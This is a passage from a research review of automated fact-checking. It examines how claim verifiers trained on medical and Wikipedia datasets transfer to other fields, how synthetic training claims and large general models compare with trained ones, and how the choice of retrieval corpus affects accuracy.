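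The empty field is a product of the format more than of SciFact itself. The original dataset links NEI claims to abstracts that its annotators had read and judged to contain no evidence. When Qiu and colleagues filled the empty field with sentences from cited abstracts, the verifier recognised 68 per cent of the hard cases. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar idea into its training method. The model sees each claim once with all its evidence and once with only the deciding sentences removed, and in the second case the right answer is NEI. Models trained this way depended more on the evidence than conventionally trained ones. Neither remedy needs an expert to label new claims, so there is little reason to train a verifier with the field left empty.

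Refutation is a harder problem, and Kumar's results do point to a real failure of transfer here. When BioLinkBERT trained on all 10,590 HealthVer examples, its F1 for refuted claims was 77 on HealthVer and 29 on SciFact. Empty fields can't explain the gap, because every refuted claim has evidence. Kumar reports that refutation suffered most in both directions, but his figures show this only from HealthVer to SciFact; from SciFact to HealthVer, NEI fell much further. Refutation may transfer poorly because SciFact's annotators wrote false claims by negating true statements, whereas HealthVer's came from web articles. Contradictions can be subtle even within one dataset. One SciFact claim is that male prisoners are ten times as likely as female prisoners to harm themselves, but the evidence shows the reverse. Mistral, trained on SciFact, relied on the matching "ten times" and missed that the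 sexes were swapped.

Another weakness of SciFact is in its claims. *Generating Scientific Claims for Zero-Shot Scientific Fact Checking* (2022) reports that models trained on the claims without any evidence scored well above chance, perhaps partly because they had seen the facts in pretraining, but probably also because of how the claims were worded. A more recent dataset had a similar problem. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (November 2026) describes a competition in scientific claim verification where teams exploited information about how the test items were paired. This made the task much easier than the organisers had intended, and the teams reported lower scores without that information.

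### Adapting a verifier with a few examples

If a verifier has learned the general task but misjudges the boundaries between a new dataset's labels, a few examples should correct the error. Pan and colleagues found roughly this when they gave their verifiers 50 examples of each label from the target dataset.

| Training (macro-F1) | Climate-FEVER | SciFact | PubHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER only | 48.7 | 56.2 | 21.6 |
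| 150 target examples only | 10.8 | 33.4 | 43.6 |
| FEVER, then 150 target examples | 51.8 | 76.4 | 40.9 |
| The full target dataset | 62.5 | 54.3 | 72.1 |

On SciFact, training on both FEVER and the 150 examples beat training on either alone by a wide margin. On the climate claims, adding the 150 examples to FEVER training gained only three points, and on PubHealth the FEVER training didn't help. A builder who labels 150 claims may therefore see a large gain but can't count on one.

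In *MULTIVERS*, Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2022), who also built SciFact, trained a verifier that reads a whole abstract at once. Trained only on FEVER, it had an F1 of 24 on SciFact and 1 on HealthVer, mainly because it missed most of the abstracts that contained evidence. Adding 45 training claims from the target dataset raised these scores to 55 and 53. Training on those 45 claims without FEVER gave 24 and 39. They think a few examples can recalibrate a verifier from another domain but can't teach it the task from scratch.

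Many scientific paper titles state a finding, such as that vitamin B6 improves immune responses in critically ill patients, so a program can produce training data cheaply by treating the title as a claim and the abstract as its evidence. Adding such data to FEVER roughly doubled the verifier's SciFact score, from 24 to 47, without any training on SciFact claims. Headnotes, the short summaries that publishers print above a legal judgment, could serve a similar purpose, though anyone building a legal verifier would have to test whether they work as well.

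Another approach is to start from a language model pretrained on the field's literature. Pan and colleagues compared BERT, a general model, with BioBERT and SciBERT, versions pretrained on biological and scholarly texts. BioBERT was on average 21 per cent better than BERT on climate, SciFact and PubHealth claims, and SciBERT 13 per cent better, though both were worse on Wikipedia claims. But the gains were uneven. After training on FEVER's short evidence, BioBERT was no better than BERT on SciFact (38 against 40), the dataset where biology ought to help most, but much better on climate (39 against 26). RoBERTa-large, a bigger general model, beat both with the same training, scoring 56 on SciFact and 49 on climate. On these figures, a builder would have done better to choose a larger model than a biomedical one.

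*Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* also reports better results with biomedical pretraining. On SciFact, its detector for chatbot answers had an F1 of 0.52 for contradicted claims and an accuracy of 35 per cent, the same scores it would have had by calling every claim false. The researchers then fine-tuned two models on 484 SciFact examples. PubMedBERT, which was pretrained on biomedical papers, reached 76 per cent accuracy. DeBERTa, a general model, reached 60 per cent, less than the 65 per cent it would have reached by calling every claim true.

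They conclude that the pretraining texts matter more than the fine-tuning examples. But DeBERTa had also learned nothing from 2,100 examples of its home task, the chatbot answers, and became usable only at about 5,300, so it might well have failed with 484 examples of any task. A safer reading is that biomedical pretraining helps when labelled examples are very scarce, as they will be for most builders in a new field.

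### Training on claims that a machine wrote

Where there are no labelled claims, a language model can write some. Pan and colleagues trained a model on FEVER to write a claim that fits a given passage and label. They then gave it passages from each target dataset, asked for six claims per passage, and trained a verifier on the results. On PubHealth, the score rose from 22 with ordinary FEVER training to 70, nearly as high as with PubHealth's own claims. This was probably because the generated set contained enough claims under each label. The score rose by three points on climate claims and fell by between one and two on SciFact, so the average improvement of 25 per cent they report depends heavily on PubHealth.

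Two experts checked 90 generated claims from each of four datasets and found that about 30 per cent had the wrong label. The most common mistake was again confusion between "refuted" and NEI. Many claims were also trivial, such as "Gilbert Rothschild was a person". The wrong labels may still harm a verifier's performance after it has trained on real examples. When Pan and colleagues added 150 real SciFact examples, the verifier first trained on generated claims scored 59, compared with 76 for the one first trained on FEVER.

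Larger models have since made it possible to do without the passages too. In *SYNTHVERIFY*, Zhao and Flanigan (2025) prompted GPT-4o-mini to list fields in which people need to verify claims, invent an evidence document for each, and write supported, refuted and NEI claims about it. They then fine-tuned open models on the output. Llama-3-8B's balanced accuracy (the share of correct answers under each label, averaged over the labels) rose from 39.8 to 59.9 on average across eight datasets. It started very low, and on SciFact and the climate claims its score before fine-tuning was 33.3, the same as if it had always chosen one of the three labels. InternLM2.5, which could already do the task to some extent, improved by 13 points.

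A more useful comparison for a builder is between training on FEVER alone and training on FEVER plus the synthetic claims. Llama-3-8B scored 44 on SciFact and 40 on climate claims with FEVER alone, and 59 and 50 with both. So claims from invented documents in many fields added something that a large stock of Wikipedia claims lacked.

The quality of the labels is still a worry. Three researchers checked 50 examples, and the machine's labels matched the majority view about 80 per cent of the time. The method for producing NEI claims also looks doubtful. The model makes a supported claim vaguer, so that "a 70% reduction in hospitalization rates" becomes "a significant reduction". A passage that reports the first would ordinarily support the second. A verifier trained on such pairs may learn to answer NEI whenever a claim sounds vague, as much legal and financial prose deliberately does.

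### Few tests start from medicine

Nearly all these experiments test transfer into medicine or within it. Researchers train on FEVER because it is large, and test on specialised datasets because those are small. Deng and colleagues did this in 2026, testing FEVER-trained verifiers on SciFact, Climate-FEVER and Check-COVID. The results are more useful to someone who wants to use a general verifier in medicine than to a company that wants to use a medical verifier in another field.

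There is little evidence on whether medical verifiers work in other fields. Apart from the two weak climate scores, Pan and colleagues report one result that is more encouraging. In the test without NEI claims, a verifier trained on 3,268 examples about COVID-19 from Reddit scored 76 on FEVER, where giving the same answer every time would score about 33. It scored only 52 on climate claims. None of the experiments described above tested a medical verifier on legal or financial claims.

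The closest thing to a test on finance is of a related task, recognising whether a passage says that one thing causes another. The task involves no claim to verify, but a verifier needs the same skill to check whether a drug causes a side effect or a tax change caused a fall in investment. In *PubMedCausal*, Kunle-John, Paul and colleagues (2026) trained models for this task on extracts from PubMed abstracts. They then applied four such models to other collections of causal statements and compared them with models trained on each collection.

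On financial text, the medically trained models scored on average 12 points out of 100 lower than models trained on financial text. PubMedBERT, for example, scored 34 instead of 51. Kunle-John and colleagues take this as a sign that financial text differs more from the medical training data than biomedical or general text does, but their other results make that hard to accept as it stands. The medically trained models were also 11 points worse on CRED, a collection about genes and diseases that, like their training data, comes from PubMed abstracts. On AltLex, which contains general text, they were 7 points better than the models trained on AltLex itself.

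Annotation rules may matter as much as the subject. Kunle-John and colleagues told the PubMedCausal annotators to leave out anything uncertain, so a statement that a drug "may cause" drowsiness doesn't count as causal. Company reports contain many similar statements, such as that rising interest rates may reduce profits. A model that correctly learned the PubMedCausal rule could skip all of them.

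## Do large general models make specialised training unnecessary?

A bank with no labelled financial claims could skip training and give each claim, with its evidence, to a large general model. Current results support starting this way. Good general models judge whether evidence supports a claim about as well as verifiers trained for the task, and the cases where they do worse mostly involve old models or sparse prompts. Training is still worthwhile when the builder needs a small model, because small models do this task badly without it. Even then, the training data increasingly comes from large general models.

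### A small verifier with large teachers

Med-V1, which Jin and colleagues built at the United States National Library of Medicine, shows how much training can improve a small model. They sampled a million articles from PubMed and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, write two claims from each abstract, one the article should support and one it should refute. They told it to avoid words such as "not" in the refuted claims, presumably so that a verifier couldn't learn to spot false claims by their negations.

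Next, MedCPT, a retriever trained on PubMed's search logs, found the ten closest abstracts for each claim. This produced about 20 million pairs, in which a claim based on one trial could be paired with another trial that contradicted it. One generated claim was that the drug aprotinin reduces blood loss during liver transplants better than aminocaproic acid does, but the retriever found a different study in which patients on aminocaproic acid lost the least blood. Many other pairs match a claim with an abstract on the same subject that doesn't settle it. The usual format of SciFact lacks NEI examples of this kind.

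GPT-4o-mini then scored the pairs from −2 (strong contradiction) to +2 (strong agreement), with 0 for an abstract that doesn't settle the claim. Jin and colleagues kept the claims that had received mixed scores across their abstracts and passed them to two stronger models, Llama 3.3 70B (2024) and o3-mini (2025). A pair entered the training set if two of the three models gave it the same score and the third was within one point. About 1.5 million pairs met this standard, of which 38 per cent were scored as agreement, 36 per cent as neutral and 25 per cent as contradiction.

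Three annotators with biomedical training checked 100 of these pairs, first separately and then together. The model panel's score exactly matched their agreed answer on 74 pairs, while the annotators' first answers matched it on 54, 57 and 69. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the panel because the sample included only pairs on which the models had already more or less agreed. Still, it suggests that a panel of general models can label medical evidence about as consistently as a trained person working alone.

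Jin and colleagues used this material to train two models, each with three billion parameters, to write an explanation followed by a score. They tested the models on 14,274 pairs from five biomedical datasets, including SciFact and HealthVer, without having trained them on those datasets' labels.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B (both 2024), before training | 0.511 and 0.515 |
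| Med-V1, built on those two models | 0.728 and 0.732 |
| Large general models, among them Llama 3.3 70B (2024), GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-5 (2025) | 0.717 to 0.736 |

About 8 per cent of the test articles also appeared in the training data, but leaving them out lowered the averages by at most about half a point.

Med-V1 therefore matched the models that labelled its training data. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the large models in the table, was on the labelling panel, so the result shows that training can reproduce a large model's judgement in a model less than a twentieth of its size. It doesn't show that medical training improves on a general model's judgement. A law firm could try the same method on court judgments, but it would need a substitute for MedCPT and lawyers to check the panel's labels.

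Jin and colleagues warn that the scores may also be close because ambiguous claims and wrong labels in the datasets hold every model to roughly the same level. They reviewed 200 cases in which Med-V1 disagreed with the official label, and judged that 68 per cent of one version's "errors" and 71 per cent of the other's weren't real failures. Usually the model's answer was also acceptable, and sometimes the claim was too vague to check. On SciFact, though, about half the errors were genuine. The review also covered only disagreements, so it missed any cases where the label and the model were both wrong.

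Some of the "acceptable" answers depend on a lenient standard. One claim lists four treatments as effective against post-traumatic stress, but the cited abstract covers only two of them. Med-V1 answered "partial agreement", which counts as "supported" in the scoring. The reviewers called this answer defensible, but a compliance officer checking a similar claim in a prospectus probably wouldn't accept it.

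Results on real documents are less encouraging. Jin and colleagues ran Med-V1 on some 57,000 citations in clinical guidelines, and it marked about 5 per cent as contradicted by the article cited. Two reviewers checked 100 of these and confirmed 32. The rest included badly worded claims, model errors and cases where the abstract alone didn't give enough information to decide. Real contradictions are probably rare in guidelines, so even a fairly accurate verifier will raise many false alarms. A hit rate of one in three is still useful to an editor who would otherwise have to read all 57,000 citations, but it is too low for such a system to correct guidelines by itself.

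### Where trained models came out ahead

Three comparisons test trained verifiers against general models given no labelled examples. The scores are F1 out of 100. Only scores in the same row are comparable, because each team prepared its data differently.

| Test | General models, without training | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact, Kumar | GPT-4o 86, GPT-5 78 | Mistral-7B 88 |
| HealthVer, Kumar | GPT-4o 53, GPT-5 42 | Mistral-7B 65 |
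| SciFact, *VerifAI* | GPT-4 81, GPT-4 Turbo 79, GPT-4o 79 | DeBERTa 88 |
| SciFact, Ortega and Gómez-Pérez | Llama 3 68 | MultiVerS 73, RoBERTa-base 52 |
| Climate-FEVER, Ortega and Gómez-Pérez | Llama 3 60 | MultiVerS 64, RoBERTa-base 45 |
| FEVER, Ortega and Gómez-Pérez | Llama 3 65 | MultiVerS 94, RoBERTa-base 91 |

Mistral-7B's lead over GPT-4o on SciFact could easily be due to chance. Of the 450 test claims, Mistral alone was right on 48 and GPT-4o alone on 40. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur 46 per cent of the time. Mistral, the trained model, also benefited from the empty-field shortcut. On refuted claims, where the shortcut doesn't help, GPT-4o scored 88 and Mistral 79.

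The result on HealthVer, where the shortcut doesn't apply, is harder to dismiss. But GPT-5 answered NEI far too often there, so it recognised only 9 per cent of the supported claims. Kumar blames over-cautious training. The explanation may be simpler. HealthVer's annotators seem to have accepted looser support than GPT-5 did, and Mistral learned their standard from a thousand labelled examples. A few worked examples in the prompt might have taught GPT-5 the same standard, but Kumar's prompt had none and kept reasoning to a minimum.

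In the Med-V1 benchmark, which includes the same two datasets, GPT-5 scored close to GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Jin and colleagues use a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning and allows a verdict of partial agreement. The contrast suggests that much of GPT-5's poor performance came from how Kumar ran it. However, *MedSNIP* cites research by He and colleagues (2026) in which stronger reasoning models were also too strict, marking correct medical text as false. A builder who prompts a general model should therefore count the true claims it rejects as well as the false ones it accepts.

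In *VerifAI*, DeBERTa, fine-tuned on about 970 SciFact pairs, beat three OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024. The shortcut can't explain this result, because the verifier received a whole abstract with every claim, including the NEI claims. DeBERTa led by seven to nine points, which is only about ten claims in a test of 122 pairs. Much of the lead came from contradictions, on which GPT-4o scored 68 and DeBERTa 82. GPT-4o had scored 88 on refuted claims in Kumar's test, perhaps because Kumar supplied only the deciding sentences. If so, better passage selection might have closed the gap without any training.

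The system's developers also report that it outperformed GPT-4 on HealthVer, but the comparison they published used SciFact. Their verifier had an F1 of 44 on HealthVer, or 48 with slightly more training data, and they give no GPT-4 score for that dataset. They had no human labels when they tested the whole pipeline and used the verdicts of GPT-4 and GPT-4o as the reference. Their verifier agreed with those verdicts on 81 to 84 per cent of claims, but for contradictions, the errors a user most needs to know about, its F1 was only 12 to 24.

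The developers also lean towards general models for other fields. Where training data is scarce, they suggest starting with a large general model to write the answers. For the verifier, they suggest either prompting a model that reasons well or fine-tuning a general inference model on difficult examples from the new field. The drug company Bayer already uses a version of the system to search its internal regulatory documents, but the developers have published no test of its verdicts there.

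The comparison by Ortega and Gómez-Pérez best matches the situation of a firm with a modest number of labelled claims. On climate and scientific claims, where labelled examples are scarce, Llama 3 (2024) scored four or five points below the better of the two trained models and at least 14 points above the weaker one. A firm that labelled a thousand claims might therefore get slightly better results than from a general model with no specialised training, or much worse ones, depending on which model it trained.

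### Knowing medicine and reading evidence

One experiment seems to favour specialised training more clearly. Buskila (2026), in *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, compared two four-billion-parameter models on 1,273 questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam. Gemma 3 is Google's general model from 2025, and MedGemma is a version of it trained further on medical material. Each model answered every question three times from memory and three times with up to three retrieved passages, and the majority answer counted.

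| Correct answers | From memory | With retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.4% | 47.3% |
| MedGemma 4B | 53.3% | 51.4% |

Medical training added 6.8 points. Retrieval made no significant difference to either model. Buskila concludes that people using a small model should look for a medically trained one before building a retrieval system.

This conclusion doesn't apply to fact-checking, because exams test a different skill. An exam candidate can use any knowledge and the passages are optional, but a verifier has to report what the documents show. Knowing more medicine could make a verifier more likely to answer from memory, as GPT-4o did with the claim about statins.

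The retrieval in this test was also fairly weak. The passages were explanations from another set of exam questions, which Buskila describes as broad but not authoritative. Exam questions usually require combining several findings into a diagnosis, so no single passage is likely to contain the answer, and a model this small may have difficulty using three extra passages. MedGemma was also trained on general medical material, not specifically to check claims against evidence, so the experiment provides little evidence about verifiers such as Med-V1.

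A general model's memory is even less reliable for locating evidence. Jin and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 to answer 40 medical questions and cite PubMed articles by their identification numbers. The numbers all belonged to real articles, but Med-V1 classified 96 per cent of GPT-4o's citations and 86 per cent of GPT-5's as not supporting the statement. When the models gave ordinary written references, about half of those that led to a real article didn't support the statement. Even if a general model can replace a trained verifier, the system still needs the corpus to find evidence.

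### One verifier for many fields

A small model trained to check claims in any field is a third option, between a specialised medical model and a giant general one. The best known is MiniCheck, whose main version dates from 2024 and has seven billion parameters. Its training data consisted of 14,000 general inference examples and 21,000 synthetic ones. It decides only whether a document supports a statement, and labels both refuted claims and those with not enough information (NEI) "not supported". Its scores run higher than scores on three labels because it doesn't have to separate these two groups, the distinction other verifiers handled worst.

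In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) tested MiniCheck and 12 general models on examples from 14 benchmarks covering subjects including news, conversation, medicine and law. MiniCheck had a macro-F1 of 81, compared with 67 for Llama 3.1 8B (2024), a model of similar size without specialised fact-checking training. OpenAI's o1 (2024) reached 89 with nine worked examples in its prompt. Worked examples helped nearly all the general models, and Seo and colleagues criticise earlier studies for leaving them out. The general models in all three comparisons in the previous table were tested without worked examples.

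MiniCheck scored 90 on SciFact, close to o1's 93. It fell further behind on a benchmark of complicated material such as financial tables, where it scored 59 to o1's 75, and on claims that require combining facts from several documents, where it scored 75 to o1's 85. Its weakness therefore had little to do with subject matter. Seo and colleagues then trained a small model on 57,000 general examples and added 25,200 synthetic claims that linked facts from several Wikipedia pages. The additional claims raised the model's score from 59 to 66 on the complicated material and from 76 to 81 on the multi-document claims. For a bank, where a single claim may depend on a table, a footnote and last year's accounts, training a model to combine facts may help more than training it on financial language.

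The team also found that about 16 per cent of its examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, and when it corrected or removed them, MiniCheck dropped from second place to fifth. The clean-up may have favoured general models a little. People made the final decisions, but they reviewed only examples where the answer from at least one of four general models differed from the label, so any error those models shared with the original annotators remained in the data.

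A smaller verifier has since caught up with MiniCheck. *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model to write a short piece of reasoning before its verdict. On a collection of general benchmarks, its balanced accuracy was 78.1, against 77.4 for MiniCheck, 77.2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and 75.9 for GPT-4o. Without the reasoning step, the same model scored 57.5. However, ThinknCheck's model had trained on the development portion of the collection, while the large models had seen no examples, so its narrow win over them isn't surprising.

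Rao and colleagues also report a lead of nearly 15 points over MiniCheck on SciFact, 64.7 to 50.0. MiniCheck's score looks doubtful, because a verifier gets exactly 50 in balanced accuracy if it gives every claim the same answer, and Seo and colleagues had measured MiniCheck at 90 on SciFact examples. That study used a different measure and a small, filtered sample, but those differences hardly seem enough to explain the gap, so something in Rao and colleagues' set-up may have gone wrong. When Rao and colleagues added 614 SciFact examples and 398 arithmetic ones to the training data, their verifier's score on SciFact rose by less than two points. Its score on claims that require arithmetic rose from 52 to 61 per cent, where guessing gives 50, so it still isn't ready to check company accounts.

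The clearest case for specialised training outside medicine comes from finance. *FISCAL* (2025) describes a version of MiniCheck with further training on synthetic financial claims. Its F1 rose from 60 to 71 and from 53 to 61 on two independent financial benchmarks. On claims made by the same synthetic method as its training data, F1 rose from 67 to 86, so testing only on such claims would have overstated the benefit. On the better of the two independent benchmarks, the trained model still found only 58 per cent of the cases it should have found, up from 46. These results show that financial training helps a small general verifier, but not whether it would improve a current large model.

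### What the newest models can do

Most of the general models in these comparisons date from 2023 to 2025. Even in September 2026, Deng and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 as baselines, the newest of which appeared in 2025. Such results go out of date quickly, usually because newer general models perform better against specialised ones.

The SciClaimEval competition of 2026 is a more recent test. Its claims come from research papers in biomedicine, machine learning and language processing, and each refers to a table or figure. Most claims appear twice, once with the original evidence and once with a copy that the organisers altered slightly so that it no longer supports the claim. A system gets credit only if it judges both versions correctly.

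Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SciTrue*, entered several models that were new that year, without training them for the task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, working alone, got 98 per cent of the pairs right on the hidden test claims. On the development claims, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both scored about 96 per cent. The team attributed most of the remaining errors on its development data to wrong labels or to alterations that no one could detect from the image, which leaves little for specialised training to improve.

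Those scores are partly due to the competition's design. Entrants could identify each pair because both items carried the same claim, and they knew that one had to be supported and the other refuted. For an earlier combination of models, Bao and colleagues found that marking the likelier item of each pair "supported" raised the share of correct pairs from 72 to 94 per cent. Fable 5's result appears to have benefited in the same way. Working fact-checkers never receive an altered copy of each document for comparison, and the competition also left out the NEI label, which has caused errors in both general and trained models.

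The newest models can read scientific evidence very well in three fields without special training, when they have to choose between only two answers. These studies did not test them on legal or financial claims with all three labels. Even if they can handle those too, small verifiers may still be useful, since a better general model is also a better teacher for the next Med-V1.

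## Is it enough to change the corpus?

A verifier, trained or general, can judge a claim only against the documents that the retriever gives it, so anyone who moves a pipeline to a new field has to change the corpus first. Sometimes that change accounts for most of the improvement. In one experiment, changing only the corpus raised a pipeline's accuracy by 21 points on one set of claims and by two points on another. The gains tend to be largest in tests where the new corpus is certain to contain the document that settles each claim. Benchmark designers can arrange this, but a law firm or a bank usually can't ensure that its corpus contains every document it needs.

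### One pipeline and six sets of claims

The main evidence that a new corpus may be enough comes from an experiment by Stammbach and colleagues. Their pipeline used BM25 to fetch five documents, a sentence selector to pick the five sentences most likely to be evidence, and a verifier to give the verdict. The selector and verifier had been trained on FEVER's Wikipedia claims and were not trained further.

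They ran this pipeline on six sets of claims. Three were FEVER, SciFact and Climate-FEVER. The others were 70 statements from the 2016 American election debates, 930 claims based on search-engine queries, and 1,169 claims from Fool Me Twice, a game in which players use Wikipedia to write claims that are hard to check. For each set, the pipeline searched four sources in turn: the opening summaries of 5.4 million Wikipedia articles, 77 million scientific abstracts from all fields, 2 million New York Times articles, and the snippets Google returned for the claim.

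| Accuracy (%) | FEVER | SciFact | Climate-FEVER | Debates | Search queries | Fool Me Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 74 | 39 | 43 | 1 | 38 | 24 |
| Scientific abstracts | 47 | 60 | 45 | 1 | 31 | 9 |
| New York Times | 55 | 39 | 43 | 10 | 36 | 16 |
| Google snippets | 72 | 50 | 36 | 26 | 61 | 40 |
| All four together | 75 | 59 | 47 | 21 | 54 | 41 |
| No evidence | 38 | 38 | 34 | 0 | 14 | 0 |

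Without evidence, the pipeline nearly always answers "not enough information" (NEI), so the figures in the bottom row are roughly the share of NEI claims in each set. On SciFact, the pipeline correctly labelled about 6 in every 100 claims as supported or refuted when it searched Wikipedia, and 38 when it searched the abstracts. Stammbach and colleagues note that an accuracy of 60 per cent is comparable to that of basic systems trained on SciFact itself.

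SciFact is a very favourable test of this idea, though. Its claims come from sentences that cite particular abstracts, and the scientific collection drew partly on the same database as SciFact's own abstracts. In one example from Stammbach and colleagues, about stem cells in kidney transplants, the best evidence was the paper behind the claim. When a client makes a claim about a contract, the system's builder has no guarantee that a document answering it exists.

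The size of the gain also depended on the pipeline. With a second system trained on FEVER, the abstracts raised accuracy on SciFact only from 41 to 46 per cent, about a quarter of the gain with the first system. Stammbach and colleagues treat this as a replication because both systems ranked the combinations of claims and sources in a similar order. That is reasonable for the ranking, but a builder deciding where to spend money cares about the size of the gain.

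On climate claims, the difference between 43 and 45 per cent is within the margin of error. Even with 77 million abstracts to search, the pipeline answered NEI to about 80 per cent of these claims, although only a third of the claims carry that label. One reason may be that the dataset's evidence came from Wikipedia. Bhatia, Lau and Baldwin (2021), in *Automatic Claim Review for Climate Science via Explanation Generation*, trained a model on the same claims and found Wikipedia slightly better than a specialist collection of PubMed abstracts and reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (59 per cent against 55 with their better retriever). They suspect the reasons are this bias in the dataset and the small size of their specialist collection, which had 123,000 passages to Wikipedia's 21 million.

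Corpus size can't explain the result in the other experiment, which had fourteen times as many abstracts as Wikipedia summaries. Wording is a more likely cause. BM25 matches claims to abstracts by the words they share, and many of the climate claims come from journalists and bloggers, who may use different words from those in the abstracts.

A pipeline can fail even when its corpus matches the claims. Players wrote the Fool Me Twice claims from Wikipedia, yet the pipeline labelled only 24 per cent of them correctly when it used Wikipedia as its corpus. That corpus contained only the opening summaries of articles, which may explain some of the failures. Stammbach and colleagues attribute the failures to the selector, which was trained on FEVER's simpler claims and couldn't handle deliberately awkward ones.

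Google did best on the three sets of less specialised claims, but its score on the debates doesn't show how badly the pipeline handled false statements. According to the published breakdown of errors, it labelled about 34 of the 48 false statements "supported" and none of them "refuted". This is probably because news sites repeat what candidates say, and a quotation of a claim looks much like support for it. Stammbach and colleagues suggest removing quotations from the newspaper corpus. A financial fact-checker that searched press releases could make the same mistake.

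### Why searching everything barely helps

If no single source suits every claim, a system can search them all. Stammbach and colleagues tested this by taking the top five documents from each source and having the selector choose the best five sentences from all twenty documents. The result was within two points of the best single source on four of the six sets, but five points worse on the debates and seven points worse on the search queries.

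The verifier still receives only five sentences, so sentences from added documents can displace better evidence. One claim was that transplanting a patient's own stem cells causes more opportunistic infections than a standard antibody treatment. When the pipeline searched only the abstracts, the selector's top choice was a sentence reporting a *lower* risk of infection, and the pipeline correctly answered "refuted". When it searched all the sources, web snippets about other antibodies and other infections scored higher because they shared the claim's vocabulary. They didn't settle the claim, and the verdict changed to "not enough information" (NEI).

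However, pooling also leads the pipeline to give verdicts on claims it should label "not enough information" (NEI), because more text gives the selector more chances to find something that resembles evidence. On SciFact, pooling raised the number of claims correctly labelled as supported or refuted from 38 to 40 in every 100, but reduced correct NEI answers from 22 to 19. Some of the lost NEI answers may not be real errors, because SciFact's NEI label means only that its own small set of abstracts had no evidence.

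Results from medical question answering are similar. In *MRAG*, Li and Zhu (2026) gave GPT-3.5 passages from a medical corpus, from Wikipedia, or from both. On questions drawn from research papers, the model answered 68.5 per cent correctly with the medical corpus and 57.4 per cent with Wikipedia. Adding Wikipedia to the medical corpus made almost no difference, with 68.7 per cent correct.

Afzal and colleagues found that medical texts received higher factuality scores when checked against Wikipedia as well as the original source document. The score is the share of statements the checker accepts, and a second source gives the checker another chance to accept each statement, whether or not it is true. The increase doesn't by itself show that the checking improved, so it may not be a counterexample.

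### Choosing a corpus before anyone has labelled a claim

A builder choosing between several sources in a new field usually has no labelled claims to test them on. Stammbach and colleagues looked for a number the pipeline already produces that would predict its accuracy.

Their first candidate was keyword similarity. For each claim they took the BM25 score of the best-matching document, then averaged these scores over the claims in a set. This average had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.05). Of the three corpora with BM25 scores, the scientific abstracts matched the debate statements best, with an average of 25.0, but the pipeline got only 1 per cent of these statements right. BM25 gives more weight to rare words, so political words may have scored highly just because scientists seldom use them.

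The second candidate was the selector's confidence. The selector gives every sentence a score from 0 to 1, its estimate of the probability that the sentence is evidence about the claim. Stammbach and colleagues took the highest score for each claim and averaged these scores. Across the 24 combinations of claims and sources, this average had a correlation of 0.49 with accuracy. For SciFact, it was 0.54 with the abstracts, 0.41 with Google, 0.16 with Wikipedia and 0.10 with the newspaper, which is close to the order of their accuracy.

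A correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in accuracy, but the measure worked quite well for choosing a source. Picking the source with the highest average confidence for each set gave a mean accuracy of 51 per cent, compared with 50 for pooling everything and 47 for always using Google. Stammbach and colleagues report that this rule found the best single source for five of the six sets. Their printed confidence scores would make it four, because Google scores slightly higher than Wikipedia on FEVER. Neither miss would lower accuracy by more than two points.

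The rule worked less well when applied claim by claim. Mean accuracy fell to about 48 per cent, partly because the pipeline gave verdicts on claims labelled "not enough information" (NEI). For a single claim, the highest of the four scores will often come from a source that the selector overrated by chance, and averaging over a whole set of claims reduces the effect of such errors. A builder should therefore use the measure to choose a corpus for each type of claim rather than for each individual claim.

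Of all 24 combinations, the debate statements with Google had the highest average confidence, 0.59, even though the pipeline endorsed most of the false claims in that case. The selector had found sentences that addressed the claims, but it could not judge whether those sentences were true.

### An encyclopedia against the research literature

The most specialised corpus isn't always the best, even for health claims. In *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification*, Vladika and Matthes used the same selector and verifier with three sources: 20.6 million PubMed abstracts, 6.6 million Wikipedia articles and Google. Of their four datasets, SciFact and PubMedQA contain technical claims from research papers, HealthFC has everyday health questions, and CoVERT has claims from Twitter.

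They conclude that PubMed suits specialised claims and Wikipedia suits popular ones. But their evidence is hard to interpret because they left out all the NEI claims and scored only the label "supported", so a program that called every claim supported would score very well. The table gives their F1 scores, using dense retrieval for PubMed and Wikipedia. The brackets show the share of false claims that the pipeline caught, calculated from their reported precision and recall.

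| Dataset | Gold evidence | PubMed | Wikipedia | Google | Always "supported" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 82.8 (52%) | 76.8 (45%) | 75.4 (27%) | 82.7 (43%) | 79.4 (0%) |
| PubMedQA | 77.3 (55%) | 74.5 (31%) | 73.2 (41%) | 78.5 (22%) | 76.6 (0%) |
| HealthFC | 81.9 (67%) | 72.0 (18%) | 76.5 (20%) | 74.5 (9%) | 76.4 (0%) |
| CoVERT | 83.4 (38%) | 76.2 (26%) | 82.5 (29%) | 72.3 (36%) | 85.7 (0%) |

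Vladika and Matthes describe the scores with retrieved evidence as remarkably close to those with gold evidence, but the figures in brackets show a large gap on false claims. On HealthFC, the pipeline caught 67 per cent of false claims with gold evidence, but only 18 per cent when it searched PubMed, 20 per cent with Wikipedia and 9 per cent with Google. Wikipedia's lead over PubMed on HealthFC came mostly from true claims, of which the pipeline accepted about 187 out of 202 with Wikipedia and 171 with PubMed. The corpus made a clearer difference on SciFact, where the pipeline caught 107 of the 237 false claims with PubMed and only 64 with Wikipedia. Allowing a "not enough information" (NEI) verdict might have prevented some of the errors, because a verifier that must choose between two labels has no way to mark its evidence as irrelevant.

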